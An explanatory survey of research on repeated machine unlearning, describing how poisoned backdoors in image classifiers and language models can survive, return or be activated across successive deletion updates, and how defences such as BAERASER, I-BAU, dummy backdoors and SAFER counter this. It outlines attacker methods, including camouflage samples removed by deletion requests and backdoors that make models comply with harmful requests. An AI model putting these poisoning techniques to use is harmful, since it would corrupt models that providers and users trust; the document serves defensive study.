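# Re-poisoning through repeated machine unlearning: how successive deletion requests can bring back harmful behaviour

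## Deletion requests, unlearning methods and backdoors

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The field developed in response to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not remove whatever a neural network learned from it during training. Researchers have since applied unlearning to mislabelled and outdated examples, copyrighted text, and data that an attacker planted to make a model misbehave. Unlearning can remove harmful behaviour from a model, but a series of unlearning updates can also bring such behaviour back or activate it for the first time. One name for this outcome is "re-poisoning".

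### Why requests come one after another

People ask for deletion when it suits them, and not on the provider's schedule. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for large language models, describe how a public service would run: the developer releases a model, people who suspect that their data went into it submit requests, and the developer updates the model and releases the new version. Then more requests arrive. The provider can process each one at once or save up several, and either way one update to the model makes one round. Safety work produces sequences too, since a provider that finds some poisoned data this month may well find more of it next month. (Carrying a deletion through to a model's weights, as opposed to a database, is a further step that a provider may or may not take.)

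Most unlearning methods nevertheless assume a single request. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, set out the repeated case as a chain of models. Let D be the full training set and f₀ the model trained on it. Round t receives a forget set Fₜ and turns the previous model into the next one:

f₀ → f₁ → f₂ → … → fₜ

At each round t, the training set D consists of three sets: the forget set Fₜ, the data being deleted; the already-forgotten set Gₜ = F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₜ₋₁, the data from earlier rounds of deletion; and the retain set Rₜ, everything else. For example, if users withdraw 100 of 10,000 training photographs in round 1 and another 50 in round 2, then during round 2 the forget set has 50 photographs, the already-forgotten set has 100 and the retain set has 9,850. The standard of comparison at each round is f*ₜ, a model trained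 from scratch on Rₜ alone. Park and colleagues require fₜ to behave like f*ₜ, but not to have similar weights.

The provider has deleted the 100 photographs in the already-forgotten set, so during the second update it can neither train against them nor use them to test whether the first deletion still holds.

### Exact unlearning

The obvious way to comply is to discard the model and retrain on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition of unlearning on this approach, requiring that training on some data and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition uses a distribution because training is random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Exactness is therefore a property of the procedure, and inspecting the finished weights cannot establish it.

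Their own method, SISA (for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), achieves exactness with less computation. The provider splits the data into disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each. Each model trains on its shard incrementally, one slice at a time, and the provider saves the weights before adding each new slice. The models vote to classify an input. When somebody withdraws an example, the provider retrains only the model for that example's shard, starting from the checkpoint saved before the slice containing the example was added.

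With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on images of house numbers 2.45 times as fast, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. Results were worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they processed 39 requests 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had learned from a small part of the data. Starting from a pretrained network reduced that loss to about two points. The time saved also shrinks as requests accumulate, and sharding helped only while the number of requests stayed below about three times the number of shards, or roughly 60 requests for 20 shards.

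Other papers adapt the scheme to different tasks. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) replaces the vote with a sum for models that estimate answers to database queries. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants for removing a whole class of images at once.

The guarantee has two limits. First, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that it holds only when people choose their requests without regard to the models the provider has released. If someone queries f₁ before deciding what to delete, the second request depends on random choices made during the first training run, and the usual proof no longer applies. The paper recovers a guarantee by drawing the shards independently, so that one example may be in several. Second, Bourtoule and colleagues set poisoning attacks aside, arguing that their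 guarantee is far stricter than a defence against poisoning requires. That is right for poison the provider has found and put in the forget set, but the guarantee does not cover poison anywhere else.

### Approximate methods

Approximate unlearning adjusts the model's existing weights. Methods differ in the data they use for the update and how they use it.

Ordinary training moves the weights so as to raise the probability of the labelled answer. Gradient ascent runs this in reverse on the forget set. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the update minimises

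L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y for input x. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective never signals that the model has forgotten enough, and the damage can spread to everything else the model does. The common remedy adds a second term, L = L_GA + λ·L_R. Here L_R is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the pre-update model's outputs there, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Papers call versions of this combination NegGrad+ or Gradient Difference.

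In fine-tuning on the retain set, the provider continues training the network only on the remaining data and relies on this to overwrite what it learned from the forget set. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes a variant with an added penalty that drives many weights to zero, and a related method that trains on both the retain set and the forget examples, with random labels assigned to the forget examples.

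Influence-function updates, as K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues describe them in *How secure is forgetting?*, estimate what the weights would have been without certain examples, then apply the difference as a correction. The calculation needs the second derivatives of the training loss, which take a lot of computation for a large network. It also assumes that the weights respond almost linearly to the removal of an example, which does not strictly hold in deep models, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. The problem compounds over successive rounds because each correction starts from weights that are already approximate.

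Teacher-student methods use the old model as a reference. The best known is SCRUB, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. The student begins as a copy of the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. Let d(x) measure how far the student's output probabilities for input x lie from the teacher's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). SCRUB then minimises

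α · (average of d over the retain set) + γ · (training loss on the retain set) − (average of d over the forget set),

where α and γ are adjustable weights. The student stays close to the teacher on the retain set and moves away from it on the forget set. Optimising all of this at once made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternate: one pass over the forget set to push away, one over the retain set to pull back, and several extra passes over the retain set at the end to repair any harm. In a chain, the natural teacher for round t is fₜ₋₁, along with whatever faults fₜ₋₁ has.

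| Method | Data the update reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Retain set | All weights, from a fresh start |
| SISA | Remaining data in the affected shards | The models for those shards |
| Gradient ascent | Forget set, usually with the retain set added | Existing weights |
| Fine-tuning | Retain set | Existing weights |
| Influence functions | Forget set, plus the curvature of the training loss | Existing weights, by a calculated correction |
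| Teacher-student | Forget set and retain set, with the old model's outputs | Existing weights, in alternating passes |

Almost every entry in the table includes the retain set, and none includes the already-forgotten set. The model can therefore train again on any undiscovered poison in the retain set each time the provider fulfils someone else's deletion request.

### Poisoning, triggers and attack success

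A poisoning attack corrupts a model through its training data. Some attackers want to lower the model's overall accuracy. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead plants samples that link a trigger, such as a small patch or a barely visible pattern, to an output the attacker chooses. K.P. and colleagues write the behaviour of a backdoored model F as F(x) = y for an ordinary input x with true label y, and F(x + Δ) = y_target when the trigger Δ is present.

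*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoor in a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs, labelled the altered images as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. The resulting network had a clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) of 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit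 sign with 95% confidence.

A user who tests such a network on ordinary photographs has almost no chance of noticing the backdoor, because the test set contains no stop signs with yellow squares. The yellow square also lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, because it interfered with recognition. A network with no backdoor can therefore have an ASR above zero, so a backdoored network's ASR should be compared with a clean network's on the same images.

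Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process. With unlearning services, the attacker may have less control at the start but more opportunities later. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish three roles in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*: contributing data, requesting deletion and querying the model. They observe that one person can hold several of these roles.

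### Four meanings of "re-poisoning"

"Re-poisoning" has no settled definition. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), a paper on cleaning models that handle both images and text, uses "re-poison" for fine-tuning a cleaned model on fresh poisoned data, which involves no deletion requests. Work on unlearning describes other ways to produce a similar result, mostly under other names. If the provider of the traffic-sign network has dealt with the yellow-square backdoor, or believes that there is no backdoor, harmful behaviour can still appear in four ways.

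One way harmful behaviour can return is forgetting reversal, in which a later round deletes something unrelated and, as a side effect, restores a response that an earlier round had removed. Park and colleagues define it as a rise in accuracy on the old forget set k rounds later (Accₜ(Fₜ) < Accₜ₊ₖ(Fₜ)). They explain that later updates move the decision boundaries, which puts old examples back in regions where the model recognises them. They measured this on ordinary images without a backdoor, so the measurements may not carry over to a poisoned forget set. The definition still applies, because accuracy against the planted labels would amount to attack success on those images. The update itself causes the reversal, and no further attack is needed after the original poisoning, so responsibility lies with the provider's choice of method.

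Re-teaching happens when the provider has found only part of the poison. The rest remains in the retain set, and any update that trains on the retain set teaches the model the yellow-square trigger again. The original attacker and a provider that was not careful enough share the blame, but the user whose request prompted the update is not at fault.

An attacker who uses deletion requests to remove a backdoor's camouflage has to plan ahead. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023), the attacker plants poisoned samples together with "mitigation" samples that hide the backdoor, then has the mitigation samples deleted over a series of requests. The backdoor gradually becomes active as their number falls. This happens because the provider responds correctly to malicious requests, and the attacker is to blame. The term "re-poisoning" hardly fits here,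 because the provider may never have seen the behaviour before.

The vision-language paper tested re-injection by fine-tuning cleaned models on 10 to 500 new poisoned samples. Models cleaned by pruning regained a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50. In re-injection, new malicious training brings back the harmful behaviour, and the blame falls on the attacker and perhaps on whoever gave the attacker the means to train the model.

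Re-poisoning can be defined as any case in which an unlearning update makes harmful behaviour appear or return. This covers reversal, re-teaching and the deletion of camouflage, provided that the behaviour that comes back is harmful. It excludes re-injection, which involves no deletion. Reversal and re-teaching can be hard to tell apart from outside because in both, ASR falls after one round and rises after another. Only someone who knows whether the retain set still contains poison can tell which occurred, and the answer determines whether the provider needs a better algorithm or a better search for poisoned data.

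### Removing data and removing behaviour

"Unlearning" can mean two things, and the difference matters for backdoors. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that the literature conflates. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set S, so it aims for the model one would get by training on the training set D without S. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour that those examples represent, including what the model learned from similar examples outside S. It aims for the model one would get by training on D without S_full, the set of all training examples of the behaviour. The two goals coincide when S contains all of those examples.

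Suppose the attacker planted 500 images of stop signs with yellow squares and the provider has found 100. Retraining without those 100 is perfect untraining and fully meets the standard definition of machine unlearning, but the backdoor remains if the other 400 are enough to teach the association.

Triantafillou and colleagues measure memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model trained with the example gives its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A single poisoned image among 500 near-copies will tend to score close to zero, because the others teach the same thing. Correctly untraining such an example leaves the model almost unchanged, so a deletion method that does nothing meets the goal, at least by the standard of influence. This is why they class erasing backdoors as unlearning, in their sense, and honouring privacy requests as untraining.

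Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing phrases "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" are unclear because they could refer to either the input to a method or its result. Giving a method a list of examples may remove a concept, remove only the examples' influence, or change nothing. The example of the 500 images supports this argument, since the provider supplies data in every case and the important difference is how much the method removes.

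A method can also fail in the opposite way, by stopping the behaviour while leaving its basis in the weights. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim at removal from those that aim at suppression, such as training a language model to decline questions about the forgotten material. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a very low ASR after cleaning does not show that the backdoor's features are gone, and that an attacker can use what remains to reactivate it. Pruned models quickly relearned the backdoor from 50 poisoned samples, which fits that warning. However, a clean model might also learn a simple trigger fairly fast, so speed of relearning is weaker evidence than it looks unless it is compared with that of a never-poisoned model.

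Shankar and colleagues grade unlearning methods for language models on three levels: suppressing the behaviour, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which they equate with matching a model retrained without the forget set. They hold that backdoors require true forgetting and that no method they reviewed reliably achieves it. Even that standard relies on the forget set being complete. If only 100 of 500 poisoned images were deleted, a model that perfectly matched the retrained one would still have a backdoor, because the retraining data would include the other 400.

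## The view that unlearning removes backdoors

Training on poisoned images taught the traffic-sign network to connect a yellow square with "speed limit". On the optimistic view of unlearning, training in the opposite direction should break that connection. An incomplete forget set need not matter, because a defender who knows the trigger can paste it onto clean photographs to make as many examples as needed, even if 400 of the attacker's 500 images are still missing. If one pass leaves part of the backdoor behind, the defender can run another.

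### Reconstructing the trigger

The defender usually does not know the trigger and has to recover it from the model. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) assumes the defender has the poisoned network and a small set of clean images, but neither the training data nor the attacker's target label. Its method, BAERASER, reconstructs likely triggers and then unlearns them.

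For each possible label, BAERASER trains small generator networks to turn random noise into image patterns that raise the model's confidence in that label when added to a batch of clean images. The training loss also rewards variety, so that the generators cover a range of patterns. BAERASER keeps only the patterns that work across many images, because a suitable perturbation can fool even a clean network on a single image, whereas a trigger works on nearly any image.

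The second stage is gradient ascent with a brake. BAERASER minimises

α · (L_clean − L_trigger) + β · Σₖ ωₖ |θₖ − θₖ⁰|,

where L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean images and L_trigger is the loss for giving the attacker's label to images that carry the recovered trigger. Minimising the expression drives L_trigger up, so the model stops giving that label. In the second term, θₖ is a weight in the network, θₖ⁰ is its value before unlearning, and ωₖ measures how strongly the clean loss depends on it. Changing a weight that ordinary accuracy relies on is therefore expensive.

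In the examples Liu and colleagues show, predictions on triggered images moved to the correct labels within eight iterations. Beyond that, each further cut in ASR reduced accuracy by more than the one before. The strength of the penalty involves the same trade-off. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a very weak penalty left an ASR of 4.4% but lowered accuracy by 21 points, while a very strong one left an ASR of 30% and lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

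### Searching again after each repair

BAERASER looks for triggers once, before the repair begins. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, had already proposed a method, I-BAU, that alternates between searching and repairing. It solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ].

In the inner problem, I-BAU holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the single perturbation δ, no larger than C, that most damages the model's predictions when added to every clean image xᵢ. In the outer problem, it adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels yᵢ despite δ. The next round searches for a new δ against the repaired model. Because the search only looks for wrong answers, I-BAU doesn't have to guess the attacker's target label. Neural Cleanse, an older defence that reconstructs a trigger for each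 label and looks for an outlier, found nothing when an attacker targeted seven of the ten labels in CIFAR-10.

Simple alternation gave inconsistent results over 20 runs. The search rarely finds the worst possible δ, and the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. I-BAU therefore adds a term to the weight update that estimates how δ would shift as the weights change. With this correction, one round brought ASR below 20% in the standard attacks with one trigger and one target, and took about seven seconds. Harder attacks needed more rounds.

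| Defence and test | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAERASER, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.74% | 0.87% | 98.76% | 98.01% |
| BAERASER, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.72% | 1.22% | 99.13% | 98.44% |
| BAERASER, CIFAR-10 | 99.26% | 8.18% | 83.92% | 74.71% |
| BAERASER, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99.17% | 7.68% | 54.78% | 48.28% |
| I-BAU, CIFAR-10, one white-square trigger | 98.28% | 12.30% | 84.94% | 83.35% |
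| I-BAU, CIFAR-10, seven triggers at once | 98.37% | 12.96% | 85.96% | 77.44% |
| I-BAU, German traffic signs, one white-square trigger | 99.18% | 3.32% | 97.69% | 99.38% |
| I-BAU, German traffic signs, seven triggers at once | 99.37% | 4.18% | 97.18% | 99.09% |

The BAERASER figures are averages over three attacks with triggers of three sizes. The two papers used different networks and different amounts of poison, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The single-trigger result on traffic signs came after 100 rounds of I-BAU, and accuracy there rose because the repair also gave the network 5,000 more clean images to learn from. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still cut the ASR of one CIFAR-10 attack from 99.96% to 4.00%, but accuracy fell by eight points.

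### How later defences compare

*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) re-ran I-BAU and seven other defences on a public benchmark. I-BAU reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 5% or less in all eleven runs, but so did plain fine-tuning, which makes this attack a weak test. Against four other attacks, fine-tuning and two related defences succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts.

Xu and colleagues also applied each defence to matching networks with no working backdoor. I-BAU lowered the accuracy of these networks by 5.70 points, compared with 3.85 points for the poisoned ones. I-BAU evidently lowers models' accuracy in general, at least in this setting, so a provider who ran it as a precaution after every deletion could lose accuracy even when there was no backdoor to remove.

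Too much unlearning also remains a problem. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removed strong backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but destroyed its accuracy on clean inputs when training continued. The paper's own method, TBAR, stayed stable. The method in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) still recovers a trigger and then suppresses it, but confines the repair to an adapter, a small set of extra weights. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the whole approach. It reports that other patterns could still set off a backdoor after its original trigger had stopped working.

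Triggers are harder to reconstruct in language models because a trigger may be a writing style or a sentence structure rather than a patch of pixels that can be optimised. BEEAR, a 2024 defence, instead searches for a perturbation of the model's internal activations. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with backdoors that made it answer harmful requests. BEEAR cut the ASR of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, ASR was still 59% after BEEAR.

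### Removing one backdoor and losing several

The strongest recent evidence for this view concerns triggers the defender never looked for. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in the same language model, removed one, and measured what happened to the rest. They used a small and a larger model from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon (French-English) families, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

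Each of the eight backdoors had a trigger of three unusual words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", for example, made the model continue in French. The other backdoors switched the output to German, made it positive or negative in tone, put it in upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors by continuing the models' pretraining on web pages. They cut some pages after 25 to 50 words, inserted a trigger and followed it with the unwanted behaviour. Each backdoor made up 1% of the training examples, and planting took 50 training steps. Gaperon's developers had deliberately included French and German backdoors in the original pretraining, so the Gaperon models needed only the other six.

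To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model on fresh pages for 20 steps. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the pages but kept the original English continuation, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of pages without triggers.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, which had previously worked almost every time. The control run left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. The model's scores on three general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the control's. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other, and removal transferred to some extent between these two and the lower-case backdoor, which was planted later. The effect therefore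 does not depend on planting all the backdoors at the same stage.

Removing one backdoor often left others intact. Removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected the French one, and the attack success rate for "Bob" and "Alice" stayed near 100% when the other kinds of backdoor were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language.

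To explain the pattern, they devised a measure called Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Suppose the question is whether removing German will also remove French. For every attention head and feed-forward block in the model, they take texts ending in the French trigger and measure how far the activation moves when German is removed. This gives a list of numbers, one per component. They make a second list for the direct removal of French, and CASD is the sum of the absolute differences:

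CASD = Σ_ℓ | shift of component ℓ when removing German − shift of component ℓ when removing French |.

A low CASD means that the two removals change each component by similar amounts. Lower CASD tended to accompany lower ASR, with a rank correlation between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model. The relationship looked like a threshold. ASR stayed high until CASD fell to a certain level, then dropped sharply.

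The correlation is less decisive than it looks, because each removal contributes a point for every training step and both quantities fall during training in a successful run. CASD also measures how far activations move but not in which direction, so quite different changes can get similar scores. A defender also cannot use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

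The triggers raise a larger doubt. All eight were strings of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings of words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. In one test, they replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to having chosen a pair that was not among the strongest to begin with, so the question remains open.

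### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose using this transfer as a form of vaccination. A developer would plant backdoors with known triggers during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope that the removal also suppresses any that an attacker had planted. Someone who receives a finished model could do the same. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) had already used defensive backdoors in image classifiers in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, injecting harmless ones to counter an attacker's.

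Iwahana and colleagues independently tested nearly the same procedure. They started with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that had a backdoor making them comply with harmful requests, and added a second, "dummy" backdoor with the same effect and the trigger word "BadMagic". Then they trained the models to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic". ASR for the original trigger, which the defender is assumed not to know, fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Helpfulness stayed about the same on Llama and Qwen and dropped by about half a point out of 10 on Mistral.

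The results for Llama show how much the dummy backdoor adds to simply training the model on refusals:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

These triggers look nothing like one another, so the model learning to ignore strange words cannot fully explain the effect. But the defender has to know what behaviour the attacker wanted. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected an unknown backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

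Bouger and colleagues found transfer between different behaviours with similar triggers, while Iwahana and colleagues found it between different triggers with the same behaviour. A real attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour, but only the test with the owls used differences in both. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and designs a backdoor to be unlike the dummy.

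### The prediction for deletion requests

If this view is right, ASR should fall or stay low over a chain of updates f₀ → f₁ → f₂. A round aimed at the yellow square would weaken the backdoor, and a later round would remove whatever remains. If removal transfers between triggers, deleting the poison the provider has found may also disable a trigger nobody has noticed. More rounds would make the model safer, though somewhat less accurate.

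I-BAU offers the closest support, since it runs in rounds and ASR generally falls as they proceed. The language-model evidence is less direct because Bouger and colleagues started every removal from the same backdoored model, so they did not test whether a suppressed backdoor stays suppressed after a second, unrelated removal.

These updates differ from deletion requests because a defender chooses them and aims them at a trigger. Each round of I-BAU searches for the most damaging perturbation it can find and trains the model to resist it. If a user asks a provider to delete 50 holiday photographs, the update contains no trigger and no correction for one. It pushes the model away from the photographs or trains it on the retain set, which may still hold the attacker's other 400 images. The nearest equivalent in the language-model study is the control run, in which the backdoors still worked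 after 20 steps of training on pages with no triggers or poison.

The person making the deletion requests may also be the attacker, as in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, where the attack success rate rises from round to round. K.P. and colleagues accordingly treat backdoors both as something unlearning can remove and as a threat to unlearning systems.

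## The view that later unlearning steps undo earlier ones

Harmful behaviour could also return when nobody is attacking the model. Suppose the provider finds all 500 images with yellow squares and deletes them in round 1, then deletes a customer's holiday photographs in round 2. The second update is designed to weaken the model's response to the photographs and preserve its accuracy on the retain set. It contains no term for yellow squares, and the provider no longer has the 500 images, so the first deletion lasts only if the second update happens not to reverse it.

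The evidence for this view comes from image classifiers, image generators and models that match images with text. Researchers deleted object classes, people or single photographs from these models over several rounds, then checked whether the models could later recognise or reproduce what had been deleted.

### Deleting classes in three rounds

Besides forgetting reversal, the later rise in accuracy on an old forget set, Park and colleagues describe a second way in which a chain of updates can fail. In knowledge erosion, accuracy on the retain set falls between one round and a later one:

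Accₜ(Rₜ) > Accₜ₊ₖ(Rₜ₊ₖ), where k ≥ 1.

Erosion can hide reversal, because a model that recognises almost nothing will not recognise the deleted classes either.

Their main test used CIFAR-100 and deleted three classes in each of three rounds. They ran the sequence three times with different classes and averaged the results. They measured accuracy on a deleted class using new test images of that class. This accuracy shows whether the network can recognise that kind of object, but doesn't measure whether it remembers particular training photographs.

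This version of NegGrad is plain gradient ascent on the forget set. Boundary Shrink trains the network to give each deleted image the nearest wrong label. SalUn assigns random labels to the deleted images and updates only the weights that matter most to them. SSD dampens weights that are important for the deleted images but not for the rest. SAFER is Park and colleagues' own method.

| Method | First three classes, after round 1 | Same classes, after round 2 | All six earlier classes, after round 3 | Retained classes, after round 1 | Retained classes, after round 3 |
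|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| SSD | 6.1% | 6.2% | 3.4% | 68.5% | 37.9% |
| Boundary Shrink | 12.9% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 63.2% | 51.7% |
| NegGrad | 16.3% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 72.0% |
| SAFER | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.7% | 77.3% |

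The most striking result is that after round 2 of NegGrad, the network recognised the first three classes about as well as the classes that were never deleted, on which its accuracy was 68.1%. It cannot have relearned the first three from data, because the second update used only images of the next three classes. The first update must have masked most of the information about the first three classes without removing it from the weights.

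A likely reason is that a classifier's probabilities sum to one. Pushing the network away from one class raises the probabilities of the others, including those deleted in round 1.

NegGrad's figure was 68.8% after round 2 and 65.4% after round 3, but the two numbers cover different classes. The first covers only the three classes from round 1, while the second also includes the three from round 2. Just after round 2, those newer classes stood at 17.1%, so the average for all six was 43%. Round 3 raised that average by 22 points, so it probably brought back the newer classes in the same way that round 2 had brought back the older ones. The average had little room to rise further, since the six classes had already reached the level of the retained ones.

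NegGrad and SalUn also failed on VGGFace2, a set of photographs of 100 people, when Park and colleagues deleted three people per round. With NegGrad, accuracy on the first three people rose from 36% to 92% one round later. With SalUn, it rose from below 1% to 38%, then fell to 18% in the pooled measurement after round 3. SSD kept accuracy on every deleted person at 0%, but by the end the model recognised only 2% of the people it was supposed to retain.

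The amount of reversal therefore depends heavily on the method. SCRUB and fine-tuning showed almost none in these two tests, although fine-tuning lost some accuracy on the retained classes. The tests also kept all the approximate methods at the settings that worked best in round 1. A provider could adjust these settings every round but could not check the adjustments against the deleted data.

### Keeping old labels below the others

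SAFER works on the scores, or logits, from which a classifier computes its probabilities. For an image x with original label y, Park and colleagues define the unlearning margin as

UM(x) = ℓ_y − max over k ≠ y of ℓ_k,

the score for the original label minus the highest score for any other label. If a network gives a deleted image 9 for its original label and 6 for the runner-up, the margin is +3 and the network still recognises the image. If the scores are 2 and 6, the margin is −4, and a later update would have to close a gap of four points before the old label could win again.

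To make the margin negative, SAFER changes the network's training target for each deleted image. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every class still in the retain set, scales the numbers to sum to one, and trains the network to output those probabilities. Every other class gets a target of zero. For each of these classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the score equals p, the probability the network currently gives that class. Each training step therefore pushes the score down, by less as p approaches zero.

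The zeros also apply to classes from earlier rounds. In round 2, SAFER trains the network not to assign the new forget images to the round-1 classes either. It needs no round-1 images for this, only a list of the classes that remain. This counters the side effect that probably restored the old classes under NegGrad.

SAFER also keeps images of each retained class close together in the network's internal representation, which protects against erosion, but this was not enough without the margin term. Park and colleagues score each method by how closely it matches a retrained model. They subtract the accuracy gap on each group of data from one and multiply the results, so a perfect match scores 1. On CIFAR-100, SAFER scored 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 over the three rounds. Without the margin term it scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.39, so a test that stopped after round 1 would have missed almost all of the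 term's benefit.

SAFER worked less well when the deleted images shared a label with images that stayed. Park and colleagues trained a network to sort faces into eight age groups and deleted 20 people per round. Every age group still had other people in it, so SAFER no longer set the correct answer's target to zero. Accuracy on the first 20 people rose from 71.9% just after their deletion to 76.0% a round later, and the pooled figure after round 3 was 78.7%. A model that has never seen a person can still guess their age, so the right comparison is with retrained models, which scored 73.7%, 61.7% and 66.8% at the same points. Results varied by several points between runs, which makes the first rise hard to interpret, but SAFER ended well above retraining. In a longer, five-round test, the gap did not keep growing.

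### Updates that pull in opposite directions

In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) attribute the return of deleted knowledge to conflicts between updates. Two deletions may require changing the same weight in opposite directions, so the second undoes part of the first.

An example network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1.0. It recognises a bed when a + 0.5b is above 1, and a crab when 1.5b − 0.2a is above 1. Round 1 unlearns beds by lowering a by 0.6 and b by 0.2. Round 2 unlearns crabs by raising a by 0.5 and lowering b by 0.5.

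| Stage | a | b | Bed score | Crab score | What the network recognises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.30 | Beds and crabs |
| After round 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.12 | Crabs |
| After round 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.27 | Beds |

Each update works as intended. But raising a helps to remove crabs, and the network relies heavily on a to recognise beds. The second update reverses five-sixths of the first update's change to a, so the network recognises beds again. Both updates move b in the same direction, so the second cancels none of the first's change to b.

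CATA looks for these disagreements. For each request t, it fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set and records how far each weight moves. Reversing those movements gives an unlearning vector τ⁽ᵗ⁾, of which CATA keeps only the largest entries. Requests r and s conflict at weight i when

τᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ · τᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ < 0.

CATA adds up the stored changes for each weight to find the dominant direction, discards the changes that go the other way and averages the rest. It then applies the result to the original weights, so each new request requires recalculating from all the stored vectors.

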